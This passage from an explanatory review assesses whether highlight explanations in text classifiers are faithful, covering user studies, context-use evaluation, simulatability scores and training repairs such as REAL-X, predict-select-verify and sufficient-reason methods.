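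### Different readers, different expectations

Aligned faithfulness is harder to verify than the only-input definition. An inspector can prove from the code what the predictor received, but not what readers expect. Two people may read the same highlight differently, making it aligned for one and misaligned for the other. A highlight could also lose its alignment without any change to the model, for example if a hospital gave its doctors a tool meant for developers.

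Jacovi and Goldberg accept much of this, writing that the expected intent depends heavily on the task and the use. They based their eight claims on argument and did not ask readers, so it is unclear how common each expectation is.

The objection rules out a universal test, but alignment can still be checked for a particular tool. The developer could state the intended claim next to the highlight, for example: "The model computed the label from these words alone, but it read the whole review to choose them." An inspector can check whether the statement is true of the model, and a survey can show whether the tool's users understand it. If users believe the unmarked words had no influence, they have misunderstood, and the developer can change the wording or the design.

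A survey of this kind differs from asking people whether they like the highlights and from testing simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg expect aligned explanations to improve simulatability but warn that measuring it won't necessarily reveal a dominant selector. For example, someone who sees "disappointed" will correctly predict a negative label without suspecting that "Iran" was the cause.

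### Replacing "piece" with "slice"

Zheng and colleagues tested whether people can learn how a selector chooses its words. They trained one model of Lei's design and one of Bastings's on single sentences from film reviews, with five grades of sentiment. Each marked roughly a quarter of the words. The researchers then made small changes to the sentences:

1. Hide one noun, verb or adjective, and let the language model BERT propose 30 words for the gap.
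2. Keep only proposals that a dictionary of synonyms lists as related to the original word.
3. Insert the proposal that BERT ranks highest.

One edit changed "a piece of action moviemaking" to "a slice of action moviemaking". Five graduate students checked 100 of the edits. They judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that in all 91 the original highlight still supported the prediction.

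The table counts only edits that did not change the predicted label.

| | Bastings's design | Lei's design |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the highlight | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Edits that changed it by exactly one word | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Share of the changes that occurred at the edited word | 29.6% | 78.3% |

The results for Bastings's design are more worrying because over 70% of the changes in highlighting affected unedited words, often five or more words from the edit. With Lei's design, the selector usually just stopped or started marking the replaced word, which seems much easier to explain. Some edits also introduced grammatical errors, such as "has" becoming "have" after a singular name, so part of the instability may be a reaction to broken grammar.

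In the user study, participants first saw ten sentence pairs, each showing a sentence before and after an edit, with the model's real highlights. They then answered 20 questions, each showing a new pair with two possible sets of highlights, and had to pick the real set. They were right in 45 of 80 cases (56%), while guessing would average 50%. Some explained their choices by grammar or unusual word use, and some reported "lots of guessing".

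The sample was very small. Zheng and colleagues do not report the number of participants, but 80 answers at 20 per person imply four. Guessing would produce 45 or more correct answers about 16% of the time. If the answers were independent, a true success rate as high as about 67% would fit the data, so the study does not prove that people learn nothing.

The participants were graduate students who knew machine learning, so other users might do worse, but ten examples give anyone little chance to learn a pattern. The models are old and small, with about 7.3 million parameters each, and took around 15 minutes to train on a laptop. The task was to recognise the selector's choices. A developer could fail at this and still use a highlight to find out what the predictor received.

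Sun summarises a more recent experiment by Warren and colleagues (2026), in which people decided whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. They could open two evidence passages for each claim, and some also saw a prose explanation. Although 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, they also found the explanations useful, especially when the verdict was correct or the system was very certain. Those who reported relying more on the AI also used its explanations more. If people treat highlights similarly, many will check the source text when it is easy to reach, which is a reason to show highlights within the full document rather than as isolated snippets.

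### Answers from a passage or from memory

Language models often receive a document along with a question, and users may want to know whether the answer came from the document or from what the model learned in training. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* tests whether highlights can show this. In one example, a passage falsely places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used what it learned in training. The researchers therefore know the source of each answer without trusting an explanation.

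They compared four ways of scoring the words in the passage:

- **Feature ablation** replaces one word at a time with a padding symbol and measures the effect on the answer.
- **Integrated gradients** adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input changes gradually from padding to the real text.
- **Attention** uses the weights from one influential attention head, a component that determines how much the model draws on each word, in the last layer.
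- **MechLight**, the researchers' own method, finds the head that most favours the given answer over its rival and shows which words that head attended to.

Small classifiers then tried to infer the source of the answer from the five highest scores. The measure is the share of uncertainty about the source that the scores remove:

I(Y; X) / H(Y)

Here Y is the source, X is the list of scores, I is mutual information and H is the initial uncertainty. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, feature ablation removed about 20% of the uncertainty and MechLight about 17%. Integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9%, although both had scored well on faithfulness tests.

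Integrated gradients was better at finding the answer in the passage. When the model answered "Ankara" from the passage, it often ranked the word among its top three. But the passage ranked about equally high when the model answered from memory. A user who sees "Ankara" highlighted learns where the answer appears in the text, but not whether the model got it there.

When the model received two contradictory passages, some highlights depended on the order of the passages. On long texts, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The pattern persisted when the researchers swapped the passages. It may come from the models, the explanation methods or both.

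In her thesis, Sun concludes that even highly faithful highlights are not necessarily good indicators of context use. But the paper also suggests that faithfulness and usefulness are linked, because feature ablation, one of the more useful methods, often does best on faithfulness tests. MechLight's results may be somewhat inflated, because its choice of head may reveal the answer's source. It looks for a head that favours the passage's answer when the model used the passage, and one that favours the remembered answer otherwise.

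All four methods produce post hoc highlights, so the results do not apply directly to select-predict models. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and no people took part. People might notice clues in the words that a classifier given only five numbers could not.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose judging a language model's explanation of its own answer by how well it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer sees the patient's details and the model's answer, and then has to predict the answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

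NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, so they eliminate a net 30% of the observer's errors. A score of zero means they don't help on balance, and a negative score means they mislead.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. They took the cases from seven data tables on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%.

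Some serious failures do not show up in the average. For the ten models with published figures, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

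A control experiment also makes the gains harder to interpret. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. These substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the original NSG. Models seem to have some special knowledge of themselves, but most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply. So a good score alone does not show that an explanation describes what happened inside a particular model.

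Researchers could test highlights in the same way. They could show people a review, its label and an edited version of the review, then ask them to predict the new label, both with and without the highlight. Since people would see the original label in both conditions, a Trojan explanation could not gain points by encoding it. The result would depend heavily on the edits. If an edit replaces "Iran" with "Hawaii", highlighting "Iran" would hint that the label will change, but highlighting "disappointed" would not. If none of the edits changes "Iran", the test will miss the hidden decision.

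Mayne and colleagues' results do not show how people would perform in such a test. Their observers were language models, the explanations were prose, and the main experiments used only questions with two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues also caution that an average may not be enough assurance when safety depends on the worst case. If a selector's highlight failed to reveal its reasons in one review out of 100, the average score would barely fall, but that highlight would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

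## Changing the training or the order of steps

In a select-predict model, the predictor learns from whatever the selector passes on, so the two networks can come to rely on information that readers don't see. Developers can keep this design but change the training, have the model predict before it selects, or require the label to stay the same however the unmarked words are changed.

### Training the predictor on random masks

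Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X so that the predictor never learns from the selector's choices. The predictor and the selector maximise different averages over the training data:

predictor: log q(y | r ⊙ x)

selector: log q(y | s ⊙ x) − λ × (number of selected features)

Here q is the probability the predictor gives the correct label y, r is a random mask that shows each feature with 50% probability, and s is the selector's mask. The predictor learns only from the random masks, as the evaluator in EVAL-X does. The selector then has to find features from which this predictor can already predict the label.

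In the invented counts for "disappointed", an ordinary predictor learned to treat the word as 95% reliable because the selector showed it only in reviews that also mentioned "Iran". A REAL-X predictor would still treat it as 60% reliable. Showing "disappointed" in those reviews would give an average loss of 0.53, compared with 0.20 for showing "Iran", so the selector would do better to show "Iran", the word that matters. A code based on the first word would fail too, because the predictor has seen "This" at the start of positive and negative reviews alike and can infer almost nothing from it alone.

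On the handwritten digits, REAL-X classified 93.8% of the images correctly, and a separate evaluator got 86.7% right from the same pixels. INVASE and BASE-X, two jointly trained methods, had similar accuracy to REAL-X, but the evaluator reached only 50.3% and 56.9% from the pixels they selected. REAL-X's predictor and the evaluator learn the same task from the same kind of masks, so the seven-point gap between them suggests that the selector had learned to exploit some of the predictor's mistakes.

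On the three artificial datasets, REAL-X always selected the control-flow feature x₁₁ and found between 93.5% and 98.4% of all relevant features. It also selected more irrelevant features. On the first dataset, 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 (1 is best), and the next-best method had 2.29. This shows that the regions were medically informative, but a radiologist cannot tell whether the model's decision depended on them.

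REAL-X can still omit a control-flow feature if the penalty is too high. In the three-bit example with an unreliable label, bit c determines whether the label follows a or b. Showing c along with the bit that applies raises the average log probability from −0.44 to −0.33. If the penalty for each visible bit is more than about 0.12, the selector scores better by hiding c. This fits the result of Puli and colleagues, whose REAL-X selector showed the right animal but hid the colour that made it relevant.

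The selector can still choose words to fit a label it has already inferred. In "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it could show "terrible", because that word suggests a negative review to any predictor.

Random masks may also leave too little to learn from in text. Liu and colleagues tried a similar idea on beer reviews in their 2025 work on selectors that settle on a narrow set of choices. They trained a predictor on randomly chosen words for 300 passes through the data, then froze it and trained a selector for another 300. The model did not work at all. They think too few of the words were useful, since only 18.4% of the words in an average review concern the beer's appearance. They didn't test REAL-X itself, whose masks show half of the text. Its predictor would therefore see more of the evidence in each review.

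### A third network for the unmarked words

Yu and colleagues (2019) instead add a third network, which is trained to predict the label from the unmarked words. Training rewards the selector when this network fails, which pushes the selector toward marking all the evidence. If the selector left "Iran" unmarked in the film review, the third network could use the word to predict a negative label.

Zheng and colleagues object that the selector can mark all the evidence and still add the one- or two-word cue they describe. This objection is weaker if the third network can see gaps where the marked words were. It could then learn to read the cue from the gaps, and training would push the selector to drop the cue. If the software closes the gaps, the third network can't learn the cue this way.

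Control-flow features are a bigger problem for this method, which fails on them for the same reason as the removal tests that Puli and colleagues criticised. In the three-bit example, the third network cannot predict the label from the two hidden bits, so it does not push the selector to show c.

Marking all the evidence also conflicts with a short length limit. If a review praises a film in ten places and the highlight covers only three, the third network can still use the other seven.

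### Two training methods from 2025

Liu and colleagues looked for a compromise between training on random words and training only on the selector's choices. During training, their method, VER, removes each selected word with 30% probability and adds the same number of unselected words at random. If the selector marks ten words, the predictor receives about seven of them and about three random others. The predictor therefore learns to judge highlights similar to the selector's current choice, which gives the selector better feedback on whether to change that choice.

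The swaps should make codes based on particular words or positions less reliable. But they don't change the number of words, so a selector could still mark one word for "positive" and two for "negative".

*Breaking Free from MMI* changes the selector's reward. Its method, N2R, addresses a problem with ordinary training, which rewards the selector for making the label as predictable as possible. The researchers took words that people had marked in beer reviews and replaced some of them with random words from the same review. Once about 60% of the words were ones people had marked, adding more of them barely improved the prediction. Ordinary training therefore gives a selector that has found most of the evidence little reward for finding the rest.

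N2R rewards the selector for the length of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the highlighted text. Inputs that resemble what a network has learned to use tend to produce longer vectors than unfamiliar inputs do. In the experiment with replaced words, this length kept growing as the share of genuine evidence rose.

The table gives the overlap with human markings as F1 scores in percent, with about 15% of each text selected. The last row combines N2R with the usual reward for predicting the label.

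| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| VER | 72.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 38.3 |
| N2R | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| N2R with the usual reward | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

N2R also raised accuracy on beer appearance from 78.2% to 82.3%. The gains on aroma are less certain because the F1 score of Lei's design had a standard deviation of 10.4 points.

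These scores measure plausibility. Neither paper tests whether the highlights contain hidden signals or whether words outside them determined the label. N2R might discourage codes, since the selector's reward does not include the correct label. But the encoder still learns from the selector's highlights, so it could learn to respond strongly to a meaningless pattern that happens to predict the label. The best-performing version also brings back the reward that makes such codes useful. A developer who adopts either method would still need to run the mask-only test and edit the unmarked words.

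### Predicting from the full text first

Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps instead. Their predict-select-verify procedure uses the same predictor twice:

1. **Predict.** The predictor m_p reads the full text x and outputs a label, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. **Select.** The selector proposes a mask h.
3. **Verify.** The predictor reads only the highlighted text. The highlight passes if m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

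Suppose the predictor labels "This movie is great. I love it." as positive and the selector proposes "great" as the highlight. If the predictor also labels "great" as positive when given only that word, the highlight passes. Otherwise the selector has to propose another.

This guarantees that the highlighted text alone leads the predictor to the label it gave the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that Trojan explanations and dominant selectors become impossible, because the selector acts only after the decision and cannot influence it. The highlight fits the evidence reading, in which the marked words support a decision that may have used the whole text.

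The procedure doesn't guarantee that the decision was based on the highlight. In the Iran review, the predictor may label the full text negative because of "Iran". If the selector picks "disappointed", the predictor may well label that word negative too, and the highlight passes. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would still change the full review's label to positive. The selector didn't cause the decision, but the highlight leaves out the word that did. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this limit and do not claim that the highlight includes all the evidence.

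Such a highlight is not a faithful explanation of the original prediction under the only-input definition, because the predictor had access to the whole input when making it. Jacovi and Goldberg call it faithful to the predict-select-verify chain because the model performs the steps the explanation describes, but those steps don't show how the predictor reached its first answer.

The highlights cannot reduce accuracy, since the label comes from the full text. However, the predictor must also handle fragments, and training it to do so may slightly reduce accuracy, as it did for Hase and colleagues.

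### Why Sci/Tech and not Business

Many highlights can pass the verification, and some are of little use. "Nice" would probably pass for the positive review of the book holder, but it hardly explains the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want highlights to be contrastive, meaning that they explain why the model chose one class and not another. They borrow the idea from research on human explanations. "Because he was thirsty" explains why someone drank water instead of nothing, but not why he drank water instead of tea.

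The contrastive version works as follows:

1. The user sees the predicted class c and names another class, ĉ.
2. The user marks a highlight h that they think supports ĉ.
3. The predictor reads only h. If it does not output ĉ, the user learns that the predictor does not treat h as evidence for that class.
4. If it does output ĉ, the software searches for the shortest highlight that contains all of h and at least one more word, and for which the predictor outputs c again.

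The explanation is the added words, which are enough to turn the user's evidence for ĉ back into evidence for c. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an automatic version, which tries each of the other classes and picks h itself, for example by choosing the longest highlight that leads to ĉ.

They apply the automatic version to a news article with the headline "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". According to the body, a software flaw that can make new phones emit a piercing ring might reduce the earnings of the company's handset division. The correct class is Business, but the predictor classified the article as Sci/Tech.

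| Text the predictor receives | Output |
|---|---|
| Headline and body | Sci/Tech |
| Body only | Business |
| Body and "Siemens" from the headline | Sci/Tech |
| Body and "Cell" from "Cellphone" in the headline | Sci/Tech |
| Body and "Users" from the headline | Sci/Tech |

The body is the highlight h for Business. Any one of the three additions restores Sci/Tech, and the search can stop there because no addition can be shorter than one word or part of a word.

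Someone who disputes the label can object that a single word from the headline should not outweigh the body, which the predictor did recognise as business news. A developer learns that the error is connected to the headline, which an ordinary highlight of "software" or "phone" might not have shown.

"Siemens" is also the first word of the body, where it did not prevent the Business label. The predictor may have learned to treat the word differently in a headline, or it may be reacting to a headline with most of its words missing. The search also doesn't show which of the three additions mattered when the predictor read the full article. Since each is enough in this test, deleting one from the complete headline might not change the label.

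The search takes much more computation if it has to add several words. There are ten ways to add one word from a ten-word headline and 252 ways to add five. With 100 unmarked words, there are about 75 million ways to add five. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated the method with nine highlights for four misclassified articles. They did not measure how often a short addition exists or test whether users make better decisions with it.

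### Objections to predict-select-verify

Zheng and colleagues criticise the procedure because it runs the predictor on masked sentences unlike its training data. The predictor's output on these sentences may be arbitrary, so a highlight could pass or fail by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by using BERT, which originally learned by filling gaps in partly masked text, and by adding randomly highlighted texts when they train it for the task. This makes the training data more like the highlights, but a highlight of two or three words still hides far more of the text than typical gap-filling does. A developer can check the predictor's accuracy on highlights of the intended length before relying on the verification.

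Even a predictor trained on fragments may predict a label from nonsense. Feng and colleagues (2018) removed words from texts step by step and found that models often kept their prediction when only a few surprising words were left. Those words would pass the verification. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that highlights have then succeeded as a debugging tool, because they reveal that the predictor responds to text that should not support the label. This is a good answer for developers, but it does not help a patient or a judge who wants a reason for one decision. For them, the selector needs a further criterion, such as the contrastive search. Choosing the most convincing highlight among those that pass would bring back the problem of persuasion.

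Zheng and colleagues also argue that selection should come before prediction, so that users can follow the path from text to label. Predict-select-verify does not allow this, because its first prediction comes from a black box. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that select-predict models do not achieve it either. Their selectors can settle on a label before selecting the text, without showing it, whereas predict-select-verify makes the early decision visible. Zheng and colleagues' order would be better if developers could build a selector with no access to the final task.

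### Requiring that hidden words cannot matter

A stricter repair requires the highlighted words to determine the whole model's label, however the hidden words change. In research on formal explanations, a set of features with this property is called a "sufficient reason". Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) distinguish three versions in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. Let f be the whole model, S the set of highlighted positions, x_S the words at those positions and z the words that fill the other positions.

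- **Baseline:** f gives x_S and z the same label as x when z is one fixed filler, such as the mask symbol.
- **Probabilistic:** the label stays the same with a probability of at least 1 − δ when z comes from a given random distribution.
- **Robust:** the label stays the same for every z in a permitted range.

The verification step of predict-select-verify is the baseline test. Whole-system sufficiency is the robust test with no limit on the range of changes. Bassan and colleagues usually limit that range to small changes around the original input. For a text model, these could be small shifts in the word vectors, which need not include a change from "Iran" to "Hawaii".

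The earlier three-bit system, whose output always equals the hidden bit 3, shows how the versions differ. For the input 101, the select-predict highlight is bit 1, which is not a robust sufficient reason because changing bit 3 changes the output. Bit 3 alone is a robust sufficient reason, because the output stays 1 whatever the other bits are. The baseline version is much weaker. If the filler is 0 and the input is 100, an empty highlight passes, because replacing all three bits gives 000 and the output is 0 for both inputs.

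An unlimited robust test also rules out hidden codes. If the word "This" at the start of a review were sufficient for "positive", the model would have to label every review of that length beginning with "This" as positive, so it could not classify such reviews correctly. The baseline test does not rule out hidden codes, because a model can treat texts full of mask symbols differently from ordinary ones.

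### How large sufficient reasons become

The robust version often requires long highlights, especially for models that understand context well. If the highlight for "This movie is great. I love it." contains only "great" and "love", the other five words can change freely, and the review could become "This movie isn't great. Don't love it." A classifier that understands negation should then change its label. A sufficient reason would therefore also have to include "is" and "I", and possibly the rest of the review, since other replacements could turn the praise into sarcasm or a quotation.

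Azzolin and colleagues (2025) show the same growth for graphs. Their test is narrower because it only restores parts of the original graph. Suppose the label is 1 if every node has at least one edge. A sufficient explanation must then contain enough edges to reach every node. Each edge reaches two nodes, so the explanation for a graph with 100 nodes needs at least 50 edges. They conclude that aiming for sufficient explanations can be a mistake, because such explanations may become as complex as the model.

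The full text is always a sufficient reason, but a short one is hard to find. There are many candidates, and checking even one can be difficult. With two words fixed in the seven-word review and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 2.4 × 10²² ways to fill the other five positions.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no shortcut works in every case. For a common type of neural network, finding the smallest baseline sufficient reason is NP-complete, so no known method solves all such problems efficiently as the input grows. The robust and probabilistic versions belong to classes that researchers believe are even harder. The robust version is harder because it requires finding a small set of features and also proving that no permitted change to the other features alters the label.

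The problem stays hard even if a somewhat longer highlight is acceptable. For n features, guaranteeing a robust reason within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest size is still intractable in general. With 10,000 features, √n is 100. For the baseline and probabilistic versions, the factor is close to n. These are worst-case results, and Bassan and colleagues note that they do not directly determine how long practical methods take. Those methods often simplify the input or work only when the model strongly prefers one class.

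### Training a network to give sufficient reasons

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a label and a highlight together. Their method, sufficient subset training, sends each training example through the network twice:

1. The network reads the full input and outputs a label and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature.
2. The software marks every feature whose score reaches a set threshold.
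3. It keeps the marked features and replaces the others with a fixed filler, random values, or values chosen by an attack that tries to change the label.
4. The network reads the altered input and predicts again.

The training loss has three parts:

prediction error + λ × (disagreement between the two predictions) + ξ × (sum of the feature scores)

The last part keeps the network from marking everything, like the length penalty in a select-predict model.

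Bassan and colleagues tested the method on images and text. They report that its highlights are concise and faithful, that it produces them much faster than post hoc searches do, and that the networks predict about as well as ordinary ones. They also argue that it is better than training on arbitrary masks, which may hide essential features and lower accuracy.

Such a network's highlights come without a proof. Training reduces disagreement on average, but any particular highlight may still fail. With a fixed filler, the user can check a highlight by running the network once more. For the robust version, a failed attack shows only that this attack found no harmful change. A proof requires the computationally intensive verification that the method was meant to avoid.

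Training both outputs together can also bring back hidden codes. If a mask symbol is the filler, the network can detect when its input is a highlight. It could then highlight the first word for one label and the last word for the other, and learn to predict the label from that position on the second pass. Both predictions would agree and the highlight would be short, so the loss would be low. Realistic replacement values make this harder because the network cannot easily detect which features the software has replaced. In predict-select-verify, developers can prevent such a code by never training the predictor on the selector's highlights.

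The table compares the repairs by the failures they prevent. "Decisive word" means a word such as "Iran" that determines the label but does not appear in the highlight.

| Repair | Hidden code | Missing decisive word | Missing control-flow feature | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Prevents codes the predictor would have to learn from the selector | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely if the penalty is low | Not prevented |
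| Third network for the unmarked words | Not reliably prevented | Makes it less likely | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| VER and N2R | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Smaller than with Lei's design on beer reviews |
| Predict-select-verify | Prevented if the predictor never learns from the selector's highlights | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented, apart from any cost of training on fragments |
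| Sufficient subset training | Possible with a mask symbol as filler | Makes it less likely, without proof | Makes it less likely, without proof | Small, according to Bassan and colleagues |
| Proven robust sufficient reason | Prevented if hidden words can change freely | Prevented for all permitted changes | Prevented for all permitted changes | Prevented if the model stays unchanged |
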